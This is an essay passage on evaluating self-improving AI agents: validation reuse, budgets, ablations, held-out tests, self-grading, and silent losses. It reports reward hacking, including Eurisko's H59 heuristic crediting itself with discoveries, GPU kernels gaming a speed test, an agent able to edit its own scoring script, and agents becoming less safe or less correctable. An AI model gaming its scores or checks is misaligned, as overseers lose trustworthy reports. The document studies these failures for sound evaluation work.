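Many systems repeatedly compare versions on one *validation set*, a fixed sample that their developers keep out of training, instead of drawing fresh tests. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows why a gain on such a set is not enough evidence of improvement if the system can also enlarge the family of models it chooses from.

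The *VC dimension* of a family of rules is the largest number of examples on which it can fit every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. For example, the family of rules that answer "yes" above some cutoff has a VC dimension of 1. It can give a single point either label, but with two points it can't answer "yes" to the lower and "no" to the higher.

In one of their examples, the system labels points on a line according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative there, and it can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this seems useful. A polynomial of degree d can fit any labels on d + 1 points. Suppose the system trains on 20 points labeled by coin flips. With a polynomial of degree 19, it can fit all 20 labels but will still be right only half the time on new points. A validation set would expose this at first, but if the system keeps choosing changes by their validation scores, it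 can end up fitting the validation set too. The same illusion arose with the 100 variants, but here the number of variants has no limit.

Their theorem concerns learning guarantees that hold for any source of data, provided the examples are drawn independently from it. Such a guarantee exists if and only if everything the system might become, taken together, has a finite VC dimension. It is not enough for each version to have a finite VC dimension on its own. For example, polynomials of any single degree have a finite VC dimension, but polynomials of all degrees together don't.

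Wang and colleagues therefore set two conditions for accepting a change. The new model must belong to a family that the designers fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K. It must also reduce the validation error by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the smallest gain worth having and ε is a margin for luck. The margin is large enough to cover every model in the family at once, and with n validation examples it is roughly proportional to

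√((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where δ is now the chance that the margin turns out to be too small. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ, however often the system reuses the validation set. This also limits the number of accepted changes. If the error starts at 30%, the best model in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is 1 point, there can be at most 20.

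The evidence required grows with the number of attempts in the Statistical Gödel Machine, but with the size of the family of possible systems under this rule. An assessor should ask about the family mainly when a developer has reused validation data. If a frozen candidate passes a test on fresh tasks, the result is valid no matter how many other systems it could have become.

The theorem also describes the worst case, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better than such bounds predict. A system with an unlimited family therefore loses a guarantee but may still improve. The rule is also hard to apply to an agent that can add tools, memory and code, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate K for all these changes combined. Wang, Dorchen and Jin worry in a follow-up, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), that a system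 could keep passing its tests while its self-modifications make it less able to learn from human correction.

### The error budget in a coding agent

In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) built a version of the Statistical Gödel Machine's test into a larger coding agent called SEA. The agent can run indefinitely, so its allowances have to add up to the budget over an unlimited number of attempts. Sengupta points out that one obvious schedule, δ/[2k × ln²(k+1)], adds up to 1.69δ, so a limit meant to be 5% would be about 8.5%. Replacing the 2 with 3.39 corrects this.

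A harder problem is that an agent's changes can affect the tasks it meets later. If a coding agent gets better at small repairs, its users may start bringing it larger ones. SEA subtracts a correction for such shifts from the measured gain, but the correction depends on a number the designer has to choose. Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantee still holds in the combined system.

SEA's experiments show how much luck can affect a single run. Sengupta ran GPT-5.5 once in each of several configurations on the same 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With all of SEA's algorithms switched off, it solved 29. With only the test for harness changes switched on, it solved 36, the most of any configuration. The test had not accepted any changes, so the seven extra tasks did not come from a lasting self-modification. Sengupta attributes the difference to chance, but SEA can also keep a good solution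 found by a rejected version, so extra attempts may have helped.

The full system solved 34, and Sengupta credits its algorithms with the gain of five. That is hard to accept, because a gain of seven appeared without any accepted change. A similar comparison with another model, GLM 5.2, showed a gain of four. This makes a real effect somewhat more likely, but that was also a single run. Neither result shows that the test for harness changes works, because Sengupta left that test out of the full system to save time. A round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the rest of the algorithms together.

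### Repairing failures without breaking successes

Improvers often learn from failures, so a change may fix tasks that the system used to fail and break others that it used to solve. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, analyse the two effects separately. Suppose the incumbent fails a share Z of its tasks. Let L be what the candidate adds to the overall score on those tasks, and D the average size of the change, up or down, on the tasks that the incumbent solved. Then

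overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D

Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks, and with a new harness it solves a third of these, so L is 10 points. If D is at most 10%, the agent loses at most 7 points on the 70% of tasks it already solved, so it has improved by at least 3 points overall. If D could be as high as 20%, the agent could lose 14 points, more than the 10 it gained, so the judge has no basis for accepting the change.

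If a judge fixes the permitted D in advance, an agent with a high enough score can never pass. With D set at 10%, this rules out an agent that already solves 91% of its tasks, because fixing every remaining failure would add only 9 points and the rule assumes losses of up to 9.1. Cai and colleagues avoid this limit with a second rule, which measures the losses that each candidate actually causes. But they prove that, for a fixed failure rate, the number of runs needed in the worst case still grows at least in proportion to 1/u as u, the gap between the agent's score and a perfect one, shrinks.

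Cai and colleagues also tested how often a judge rejects good changes, using DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. Three ways of generating harness changes produced 288 outputs. With 48 validation tasks in each of four settings, the judge accepted two of the 288 outputs. Cai and colleagues then retested the incumbents and all the working candidates on separate tasks. Depending on the method, between 26% and 39% of the outputs appeared to meet the target for improvement. These shares are very uncertain, and some of the apparent successes were probably due to luck.

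For one rejected change, however, further runs supported a real gain of at least 5.6 points on the retest tasks, with 95% confidence. In the original validation, its repairs had seemed to add 14.6 points, above the target of 5. But with 48 tasks, the margin of error was so wide that the true gain could have been as low as 3.8 points, so the judge rejected the change.

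## Making the comparison fair

A statistical test can show that a difference in scores between two versions of a system is unlikely to be chance, but not what caused it. If the new version gets five attempts at each task and the old version gets one, a higher score could come from the extra attempts alone, even if both are tested on a thousand tasks. Before attributing a gain to self-modification, an assessor should check whether the versions had equal budgets, how strong the starting version was, how much of the gain remains without the self-modification, and whether the gain appears again in new runs, on new tasks and with other models.

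The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) of 2025 and AIDE² of September 2026 pass some of these checks and omit others. Both programs kept their AI models fixed, so their gains came from changes to the harness.

### How the two programs work

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) start with a simple coding agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It can run commands, and it can view or overwrite whole files. The program keeps an archive of agents, and a round goes like this:

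1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, usually reads the record of one task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, about 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, the strongest agents attempt another 140.
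5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of picking a parent with score s and n working children is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.1. One that solves 20% and has no children gets about half that, so weak agents still have a chance to produce something better. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench Verified scored lower than their own parents.

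The program's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified and, in a separate run, from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The program had learned to view and replace parts of files, make several attempts at a task, and have a model choose the best attempt.

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who work at the company Weco AI, describe AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code, a score to raise and a fixed sum of money. It sees a public score after each edit and finally hands in one solution, which the program scores on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score over T tasks:

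g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and rewrites the incumbent's code. The rewrite replaces the incumbent only if it gets a higher grade. In one 8-day run, the second agent proposed 99 rewrites and the program accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which took two years of human engineering, gets 0.749.

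In June 2026, Li and colleagues proposed four criteria for *recursive self-design*. The system's design must be open to inspection and change, an AI-driven process must propose the changes, feedback from tasks must influence which changes are kept, and later rounds must start from the kept changes. They rate the DGM as fully meeting all four. They give STOP only partial credit on the first criterion because its model's weights are fixed, although the DGM's are fixed too. AIDE² also seems to meet all four. The criteria identify programs that redesign AI systems, but a program could meet all four without improving.

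### Equal budgets

Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with a version in which the original agent did all the editing. Both made 80 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, but the DGM run cost about $22,000 and the other about $10,000. Testing probably accounts for much of the difference, since about 51% of the DGM's new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% in the other run, and testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350.

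For $22,000, the fixed editor could have made roughly 176 attempts instead of 80. Zhang and colleagues reply that a costly method that keeps improving is better than a cheap one that stalls. The fixed editor's gains shrank early, but only a run with the larger budget could show whether it had stalled.

The DGM's better agents also generally cost more per task than the original, which is unsurprising if they make several attempts. A fair control would let the original agent make several attempts too, with the same model choosing among them, until it had spent as much per task. Without that control, part of the rise from 20% to 50% may come from spending more on each task.

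Counting rounds is therefore not enough. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) identifies testing as the main bottleneck in such programs and compares methods by processor hours, elapsed time and the cost of model calls.

AIDE² passes the check on running costs because every version gets the same budget per task for model calls and running code. The final agent improved by using that budget differently. The starting agent always builds on its highest-scoring solution and puts the full history of its attempts into its prompts. The final agent divides its work among five strategies, and every five steps it tries to improve the best solution with a different strategy. It also replaces the history with a short summary and lists recurring error messages only when at least 15% of its attempts have had bugs. By the end of a run, its prompts are typically 7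 to 50 times shorter than the starting agent's, so the same budget can buy more steps.

These budgets don't include the eight-day search that produced the final agent. A developer deciding whether to run such a search has to weigh its cost against the savings from later use. Srikanth and colleagues also didn't test other uses of the same computing time, such as 99 separate rewrites of the starting agent.

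### A strong baseline

A weak starting version makes large gains easy. The DGM's first agent had to overwrite a whole file to change one line, so a better editing tool was an obvious improvement. Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a simple agent, but they also compared the result with human-designed agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the DGM's best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose score the benchmark's team had reproduced, but fell short of the best closed-source ones. On Polyglot, it beat Aider, which human developers had been testing on that benchmark for a year.

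A poor baseline can greatly exaggerate a gain. In *Hyperagents*, the paper on the DGM's successor, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. The starting agent scored 0% because its answers were in the wrong format, and the improved agents reached a median of 71%. Random guesses in the right format would have scored about 50%, and an existing reviewing agent scored 63%. The 95% confidence interval for the improved agents' median was 59% to 75%, which includes 63%, so they may not have been better than the existing agent.

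Weco's production agent is a better baseline for AIDE² because it does well on FML-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. But on ALE-Bench, which uses problems from programming contests, it scored slightly lower than AIDE²'s pared-down starting agent, so beating the production agent there shows little about how AIDE² compares with good human engineering.

### Removing the self-modification

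Zhang and colleagues ran three ablations of the DGM. The Polyglot scores here are for the 50 tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always edits the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

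On SWE-bench Verified, the full program gained 30 points, and a version without self-improvement gained 19. That leaves 11 points, a little over a third of the gain, for letting improved agents do the editing. On Polyglot, the full program gained 24 points, and the version without self-improvement gained 14.

Even the 11 points are hard to credit to self-improvement alone, because the DGM spent more than twice as much money. The fixed editor was also the weak original agent, and it had to edit code that was increasingly unlike its own. Rong He (2026) reports in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* that the share of the fixed editor's attempts that produced a working agent fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second, while the share with self-editing rose from 43% to 55%. The average working rewrite changed the score by +1.1 points with self-editing and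 −0.7 points with the fixed editor, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The clearest benefit of self-editing was therefore that it produced more working candidates. A strong fixed editor built by people might have produced just as many, but the ablation that would test this is missing.

The version in the last row lacked both the archive and any selection by score, so the archive alone doesn't explain the 27-point gap. That version replaced each agent with the next working one, even if the new one was worse. Always editing the best scorer reached 39.7%, so about 17 of the 27 points came from selecting by score and about 10 from also branching from weaker agents.

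The feedback also needs an ablation. The DGM shows o1 a failed task so that the next rewrite will address a real weakness. Rong He found that in 12 of 145 rewrites in the public logs, the child solved the task that had prompted its rewrite. About 16 would be expected if the choice of failed task made no difference. The feedback may still have been useful, since a general improvement could help with every failure equally. In a controlled experiment with a small model, Qwen3-4B, showing the model its own failure made it 20 percentage points more likely to fix that failure than showing it a similar one did.

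AIDE² has no ablation of this kind, because Weco's production agent did all the rewriting in the main run. By the DGM's standards, the main run is itself the version without self-improvement, although with a much stronger rewriter. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for the next, but the main run can only show a task gain from a fixed, outside rewriter. In a separate test, they used one of the discovered agents as the rewriter, but the result was inconclusive.

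They also didn't remove the changes one at a time, and they say it is unclear which ones matter. At least one, a rule meant to avoid solutions that scored high by luck, didn't affect the held-out results. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule over the runs behind those results, it never changed which solution the agent submitted.

### Repeated runs

Zhang and colleagues report only one run each for the DGM and its ablations on SWE-bench Verified, so the most important comparison, 50% against 39%, is between two single runs. They repeated only the full DGM, and only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

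Rong He simulated how much such runs might vary. The simulated rewrites had no effect on average, though some helped and others did harm, and the simulation used the DGM's own rules for choosing parent agents. The middle 90% of simulated runs reached a best score of 37% to 65% with the DGM's settings and 31% to 59% with the fixed editor's, so a second pair of real runs could easily put the fixed editor ahead. The simulated curves also looked much like the real ones, so the DGM's scores could rise even if its editor's rewrites didn't help on average. The gain can still be real, because selection keeps the rewrites that happen to help.

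*Hyperagents* has better evidence on this point, with five runs of every method. One task was to write the reward that teaches a simulated four-legged robot to move. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, then were tested on writing one for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The median score rose from 0.060 to 0.372 with self-improvement and to 0.213 without it. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.355 to 0.436 and 0.180 to 0.348, don't overlap. The gain without self-improvement was about half the gain with it, a slightly smaller share than in the DGM.

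Srikanth and colleagues repeated the full AIDE² run twice. The repeats accepted two and four rewrites, compared with seven in the first run, so the first run may not be typical. The researchers ran the held-out tests only on agents from that first run. Its seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by an average of 0.011, but the researchers treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise, so luck may have helped some of the rewrites pass.

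### Held-out tests

The DGM scored 50% on SWE-bench Verified, but it used the same tasks to choose parents and find its best agent, so this is not a held-out result. o1 also received the benchmark's private tests for the tasks it diagnosed. Zhang and colleagues inspected the code by hand and found no sign that the agents had memorised answers.

The full Polyglot result comes closer to a fair comparison. The benchmark has 225 tasks, and the search used about 60 of them. If the agents did as well as before on the 50 tasks in the table, their scores on the other 175 rose from about 14% to 29%. Almost all of those 175 tasks were new, and the gain of about 15 points on them was smaller than the 24 points on the tasks that guided the search.

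SWE-bench Verified has since lost its value as a measure. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that models have increasingly seen its problems and solutions in training. OpenAI also audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about one in six tasks in the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records a top score of 97% in September 2026 and says the company no longer tests new models on the benchmark. The DGM's gain is still informative because both agents used the same model and faced the same faulty tests. But a new harness might also make it easier for a model to use a solution it remembers, so a claim made today needs a different benchmark.

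AIDE²'s private grade protects against one kind of overfitting. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the program rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public score. But the grade is hidden only from the agent working on the tasks. The rewriter sees it, and the program uses it to choose the winner, so the final 0.778 is not a held-out score either. One accepted change also repaired a script that failed every test case whenever one crashed. The repair was sensible, but it could raise the grade without making the agent better at research.

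The real held-out tests are four outside benchmarks. MLE-Bench consists of machine-learning competitions, and the WeatherBench 2 task is to improve a physics-based forecasting program. Higher is better in every column, and the margins are one standard error.

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
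| After step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| After step 85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Weco's production agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

Both discovered agents beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, which is good evidence of a task gain. But the last two accepted rewrites, at steps 63 and 85, clearly helped only on ALE-Bench, and the scores on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2 slipped slightly. Someone who saw only the private grade would have expected steady progress.

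The final agent's lead over the production agent also varies by benchmark. It is clear on ALE-Bench, where the production agent was weak, but small on MLE-Bench and negligible on FML-Bench. The lead is large on WeatherBench 2, but that result comes from a single task with three repetitions. The discovered agents found the same kind of fix every time, while the starting and production agents each found a comparable fix at most once. On a separate set of tasks, the final agent reward-hacked less than the starting agent.

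### Transfer

The DGM's improvements carried over well from SWE-bench Verified to Polyglot, but poorly in the other direction. The agent developed on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent and 30.7% for the agent developed on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20% for the original. That is a difference of nine tasks out of 200, which could be luck.

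Changing the model gave similarly mixed results.

| Benchmark | Model | Original agent | Best DGM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models. The first two rows support this, but the last two show a gain of only about three tasks each. The Polyglot agent was developed with o3-mini, and its changes seem to address that model's weaknesses. The original agent already did better with either Claude model than the best DGM agent did with o3-mini.

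The gains from AIDE² held up in a broader test. Weather forecasting was unlike any task in its search, and the WeatherBench 2 and FML-Bench results used different models from the one that guided the selection. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final harness, while Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the starting harness. The starting harness did poorly at this budget partly because its growing prompts exceeded the model's limit and ended 48 runs early. On MLE-Bench, though, Fable 5 did about equally well with either harness, so a developer who changes the model should measure the harness gain again.

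## Checking the judge for errors and gaming

Even with equal budgets and repeated runs, a comparison is unreliable if the score is wrong. A system may grade its own work badly, or it may find a way to raise the score without doing the task any better. Even when the score is accurate, the system can get worse in ways the score doesn't measure.

### When a system grades its own answers

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. For example, confirming that 101 × 103 = 10,403 is quicker than finding those two factors from 10,403. A model that checks better than it produces can therefore improve without outside help by writing many answers, keeping the ones it judges correct and training on them. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this filtering helps, a quantity they call the generation-verification gap.

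Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right, a the share of right answers that it approves, and b the share of wrong answers that it approves. The accuracy of the answers it keeps is then

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

This is higher than p only if a is greater than b. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the result could be any of these:

| Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Accuracy of the kept answers |
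|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |

The outcome in the last row can happen when the same misconception affects both the model's answers and its checking. If the model scores itself, every row looks like a complete success, because the model approves of everything it kept. A rising self-score is therefore no evidence of improvement. To find out which row applies, an assessor has to compare how often the model approves right and wrong answers on a sample of tasks with known answers. This check is worth repeating, because training removes only the errors the model can recognise.

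The way a model checks its work can determine whether filtering helps. Song and colleagues had models from the Qwen-1.5 family judge their own answers to school mathematics problems. When the models gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning, the scaled gain from filtering was +7.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model but −6.1% for the 14-billion-parameter model. When the larger model reasoned before giving a yes-or-no verdict, its result rose to +1.8%.

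In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning unaided. When they asked models to review and revise their answers without telling them whether the first attempt was right, accuracy generally fell. In some earlier studies that reported success, researchers had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. Huang's results came from models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they are weak evidence about what a model can do now.

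### One model as worker, judge and improver

A more recent test comes from Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*. Their method, MASS, is for open-ended research, where there is no answer key and even experts may struggle to grade the work. A single model, Qwen3.6-27B, filled every role:

1. The model worked on a research task as a team of copies of itself. A written plan set out what each copy should do, what it should report and in what order the copies should work.
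2. The model compared the result with its best earlier one and explained which it preferred.
3. It used this feedback to rewrite the plan, and kept whichever plan had produced the preferred result.
4. After several rounds, it did each task 18 times with the best plan, ranked the results and trained on the records of the top 15.

Lee and colleagues removed the plans from the training prompts so that the model would learn to organise such work without a plan. The training covered eight tasks in finance, pharmacy and robotics. They then repeated the whole cycle with the updated model.

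Two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judged the finished work, and the training did not use their verdicts. On three held-out tasks, they preferred the trained model's work to the original model's in 53.9% of verdicts after one cycle and 69.9% after two. Each judge assessed every pair of results three times, so the 180 verdicts after the first cycle cover only 30 pairs. The trained model was then ahead on just one of the three tasks.

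Agreement between the model's verdicts and those of the outside judges also rose, from 73% to 91% after one cycle and 93% after two, although the training records contained no examples of judging. This is good evidence that the model came to judge more like GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but weaker evidence that it came to judge correctly, because all three models might reward a polished report of a flawed experiment. The model's ranking also let through some faulty work, including a training record with a check that counted missing values as a pass. Blind grading by human experts, or reports with planted errors, would be a better test of the judge.

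Lee and colleagues intend MASS for cases where the model is the best judge available, but they could evaluate it only because better judges existed. That was a sensible place to start. However, anyone who applies MASS to the strongest model in the world would have to assume that the model's self-judgment fails no more often than Qwen's did, because no stronger model could check it.

Public benchmarks give a more mixed picture.

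| Benchmark | What decides the score | Original model | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench (research papers) | AI judges | 1.58 out of 10 | 2.40 out of 10 |
| AstaBench (research projects) | An AI judge with a checklist | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| ScienceAgentBench (scientific programs) | Automatic checks of the output | 28.8% | 31.7% |
| DSBench (data modelling) | Accuracy on hidden data | 0.473 | 0.482 |
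| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Automatic tests | 37.5% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Automatic tests | 62.6% | 61.1% |

On the four benchmarks without an AI judge, two scores rose and two fell, and none of the changes is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The largest gain is on MLR-Bench, where a missing paper scores zero. The original model delivered 31 of 60 papers and the final model delivered 50. The average score of delivered papers fell from 3.07 to 2.88, though the extra papers may have been on harder topics. Finishing more papers is a real improvement, but it doesn't show that the model writes better ones. Teamwork can't explain the gain, because no model delegated work in the MLR-Bench runs.

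Much of what the model learned from MASS seems to be a habit of delegating rather than a new ability. On the private tasks, the original model delegated work in 1 of 110 attempts, compared with 48 after the first cycle and 87 after the second. But when Lee and colleagues told the original and once-trained models to organise a team, both did so every time, and the trained model's share of the verdicts was 53.5%, compared with 62.4% without the instruction.

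In an ablation that tests self-correction more directly, Lee and colleagues let the untrained Qwen model judge and revise its own plans for 20 rounds. On 11 of 12 tasks, at least one round produced work that won all six outside verdicts against the model's ordinary output. This may not be an advance on the 2023 result, because it counts only the best round so far, and good rounds were often followed by bad ones. On one task, the model used the same plan twice in a row. The first attempt won all six verdicts, while the second got stuck in a loop and lost all six. If luck alone gave each attempt a 15% chance of winning every verdict, 20 attempts would include such a win on 96% of tasks.

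By contrast, one of AIDE²'s rejected rewrites had a language model choose between solutions in a knockout contest. Srikanth and colleagues report that this put the grade 0.090 below the incumbent's, far outside the range they treat as noise. This result comes from one rewrite with one model. Together, the 2026 results no longer support a general rule that models can't improve their own work, but they also don't support trusting a model's verdict without checking it.

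### The heuristic that took the credit

*Reward hacking* means raising a score without doing better at what it was meant to measure. One of the earliest examples in a self-modifying program comes from Eurisko. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes the program, which ran on heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as trying to generalise any operation that has often succeeded. It stored heuristics in the same form as the ideas it studied, so it could use heuristics to examine, rewrite and create other heuristics.

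Each heuristic had a "worth" from 0 to 1,000, which partly reflected how much computing time it had wasted and how often changes to it had been fruitful. When several heuristics applied, the program could use worth to choose among them. It kept similar scores for the things it studied. In a game about designing space fleets, the worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 because enough armour made a ship immune to them in simulated battles.

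This kind of record-keeping often worked as intended. Eurisko once generalised a heuristic by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was never any more useful, so the program deleted it and wrote several rules against similar changes. It then tracked how those rules performed and permanently kept two, one in altered form.

In Lenat's program Eurisko, a new heuristic called H59 quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat couldn't at first see what made it so good. When he monitored it, he found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it received credit for discoveries it had not made. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest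 of the program could not modify it.

H59's score was nearly perfect, so the score could not have exposed the trick. Lenat caught it because he wanted to know how H59 had got that score. An assessor should also check how the highest-scoring candidates got their scores, because they are the most likely to have benefited from a flaw in the scoring.

Eurisko's best-known success also relied on loopholes. Its fleets won a national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and made no difference. This design would be useless to a real navy, but Lenat's goal was to win the tournament, so the win was legitimate. The same behaviour counts as reward hacking or as good play depending on the stated goal. The organisers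 changed the rules after the first win, which made many of the designs useless, but most of Eurisko's general heuristics about the game still applied.

Lenat helped Eurisko win. About every 12 hours of machine time, he removed heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to the program.

Some of the credit also belongs to how people had set up the program. Lenat and Brown (1983), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, concluded that the critical factor in the two programs' successes and failures was how they represented ideas. AM, the earlier program, defined each mathematical concept by a short piece of code in the language Lisp. Changing the word *set* to *list* in the code for "a set whose members are all sets", for example, gives "a list whose members are all lists". Because Lisp is so close to mathematics, small edits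 like this often produced a meaningful concept.

The same edits almost always ruined heuristics, which were long blocks of code. Over six years, Lenat divided them into many small labelled parts, reducing the average piece from 60 lines to 3, and edits began to produce useful heuristics again. Someone who looked only at the finished program might have credited its heuristics with an improvement that came largely from Lenat's redesign.

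In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) remarks that Lenat's attempt to explain AM's problems was unusual in a field that tended to abandon its projects after a brief moment of fame. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, more harshly called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to establish why it succeeded and failed. Both points seem fair. Lenat and Brown offered a plausible explanation, but a controlled test would have run the same heuristics with the old and new representations and compared the results.

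### Speedups that disappear in use

Gaming has also occurred in recent self-improving programs, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. In AIDE², however, the final agent gamed less than the initial agent, even though the program never selected against gaming.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on GPU kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. The agents had to replace standard kernels with faster ones, and they saw only how fast each new kernel ran by itself on a fixed test. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train three kinds of neural network. They counted a kernel as a hack if it was more than 1.02 times as fast as the standard one in the isolated test but either crashed during training or lost more than half its speedup there.

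Across 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, the starting agent hacked in 21 (55%), the agent at step 47 in 15 (39%), and the final agent in 12 (32%). Weco's human-designed production agent hacked in 15 (39%), so the final agent's lead over it is three combinations, which could easily be chance.

This definition doesn't require guessing what an agent intended, but it can also count a kernel as a hack when the agent wrote it in good faith and it happened to suit the test better than real use. A kernel with no speedup never counts as a hack, so an agent could lower its hacking rate by finding fewer speedups. Reports of the hacking rate should therefore also give the number of kernels that still run faster during training.

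The reason the rate fell is also unclear. One accepted change added a sentence to every code-writing prompt reminding the agent that a hidden test would score its solution and that it should prefer general approaches. That sentence might account for much of the drop, and a simple ablation that deletes it could test this.

One accepted rewrite in AIDE² repaired a scoring script that was part of a held-out evaluation, so the agent's code could affect how the program graded it. Another rewrite with the same access could have inflated the agent's scores. A developer can guard against this by running the final scoring on a separate machine, with a copy of the script that the agent could never edit.

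### Losses nobody measured

A system can raise an accurately measured score while harming something the score doesn't measure. Eurisko did this when it modified its own code. It found that one Lisp test for equality, EQ, was faster than another, EQUAL, and could often replace it. But EQ checks whether two things are the same object in memory, while EQUAL checks whether they have the same contents, so two separate copies of a list are EQUAL but not EQ. Some of the replacements made Eurisko faster, but most introduced bugs, and a judge that measured only speed would have accepted them anyway.

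A system can also lose some of its ability to make further changes. Lenat reports that Eurisko once produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. It was one of the first to be eliminated, which ended the problem. If it had deleted itself last, the program might have kept its performance on current tasks while losing much of what it had learned about finding new ideas. In a milder case, Srikanth and colleagues say that the agents AIDE² discovered are complex and hard to interpret, which could make them harder for people to maintain. A system may also become less able to learn from correction while still passing its tests, as the discussion of validation sets noted.

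Training with MASS may have weakened other skills. The model trained on research tasks, and its scores on both coding benchmarks fell after each cycle. Each decline is small enough to be chance, but Lee and colleagues could notice the pattern only because they tested skills that the training had not targeted.

Safety behaviour can decline too. In 2025, Shuai Shao and colleagues introduced the term "misevolution" for self-modification that goes wrong in unintended ways. They found that agents could become less safe as they accumulated memories of past tasks, and could introduce security flaws when they built and reused their own tools. A memory of what pleased earlier users may help an agent with its next task but also make it too willing to comply, and a score for completed tasks would reflect only the benefit.

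To catch such losses, the assessor has to choose before the run begins which properties must not get worse, and test both versions on them. A report of "no significant decline" is weak reassurance if the test was small. Suppose an agent refuses 90% of harmful requests, and each version is tested on a separate sample of 100. The true refusal rate would have to fall by about 10 points before an ordinary significance test had even a 50% chance of detecting the drop. It is better to set the largest acceptable loss in advance, say 2 points, and accept the change only if the data make a larger loss unlikely. This takes many more tests, so a developer can realistically protect only a few properties this way.

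### When the standard changes

"Better" becomes ambiguous once a system can change the standard by which it judges itself. Imagine a program that writes summaries and at first scores them only on accuracy. It changes its standard to weigh accuracy and brevity equally, then makes two changes to how it writes.

| Version | Accuracy | Brevity | Score by the new standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 20 | 55 |
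| Second | 85 | 60 | 72.5 |
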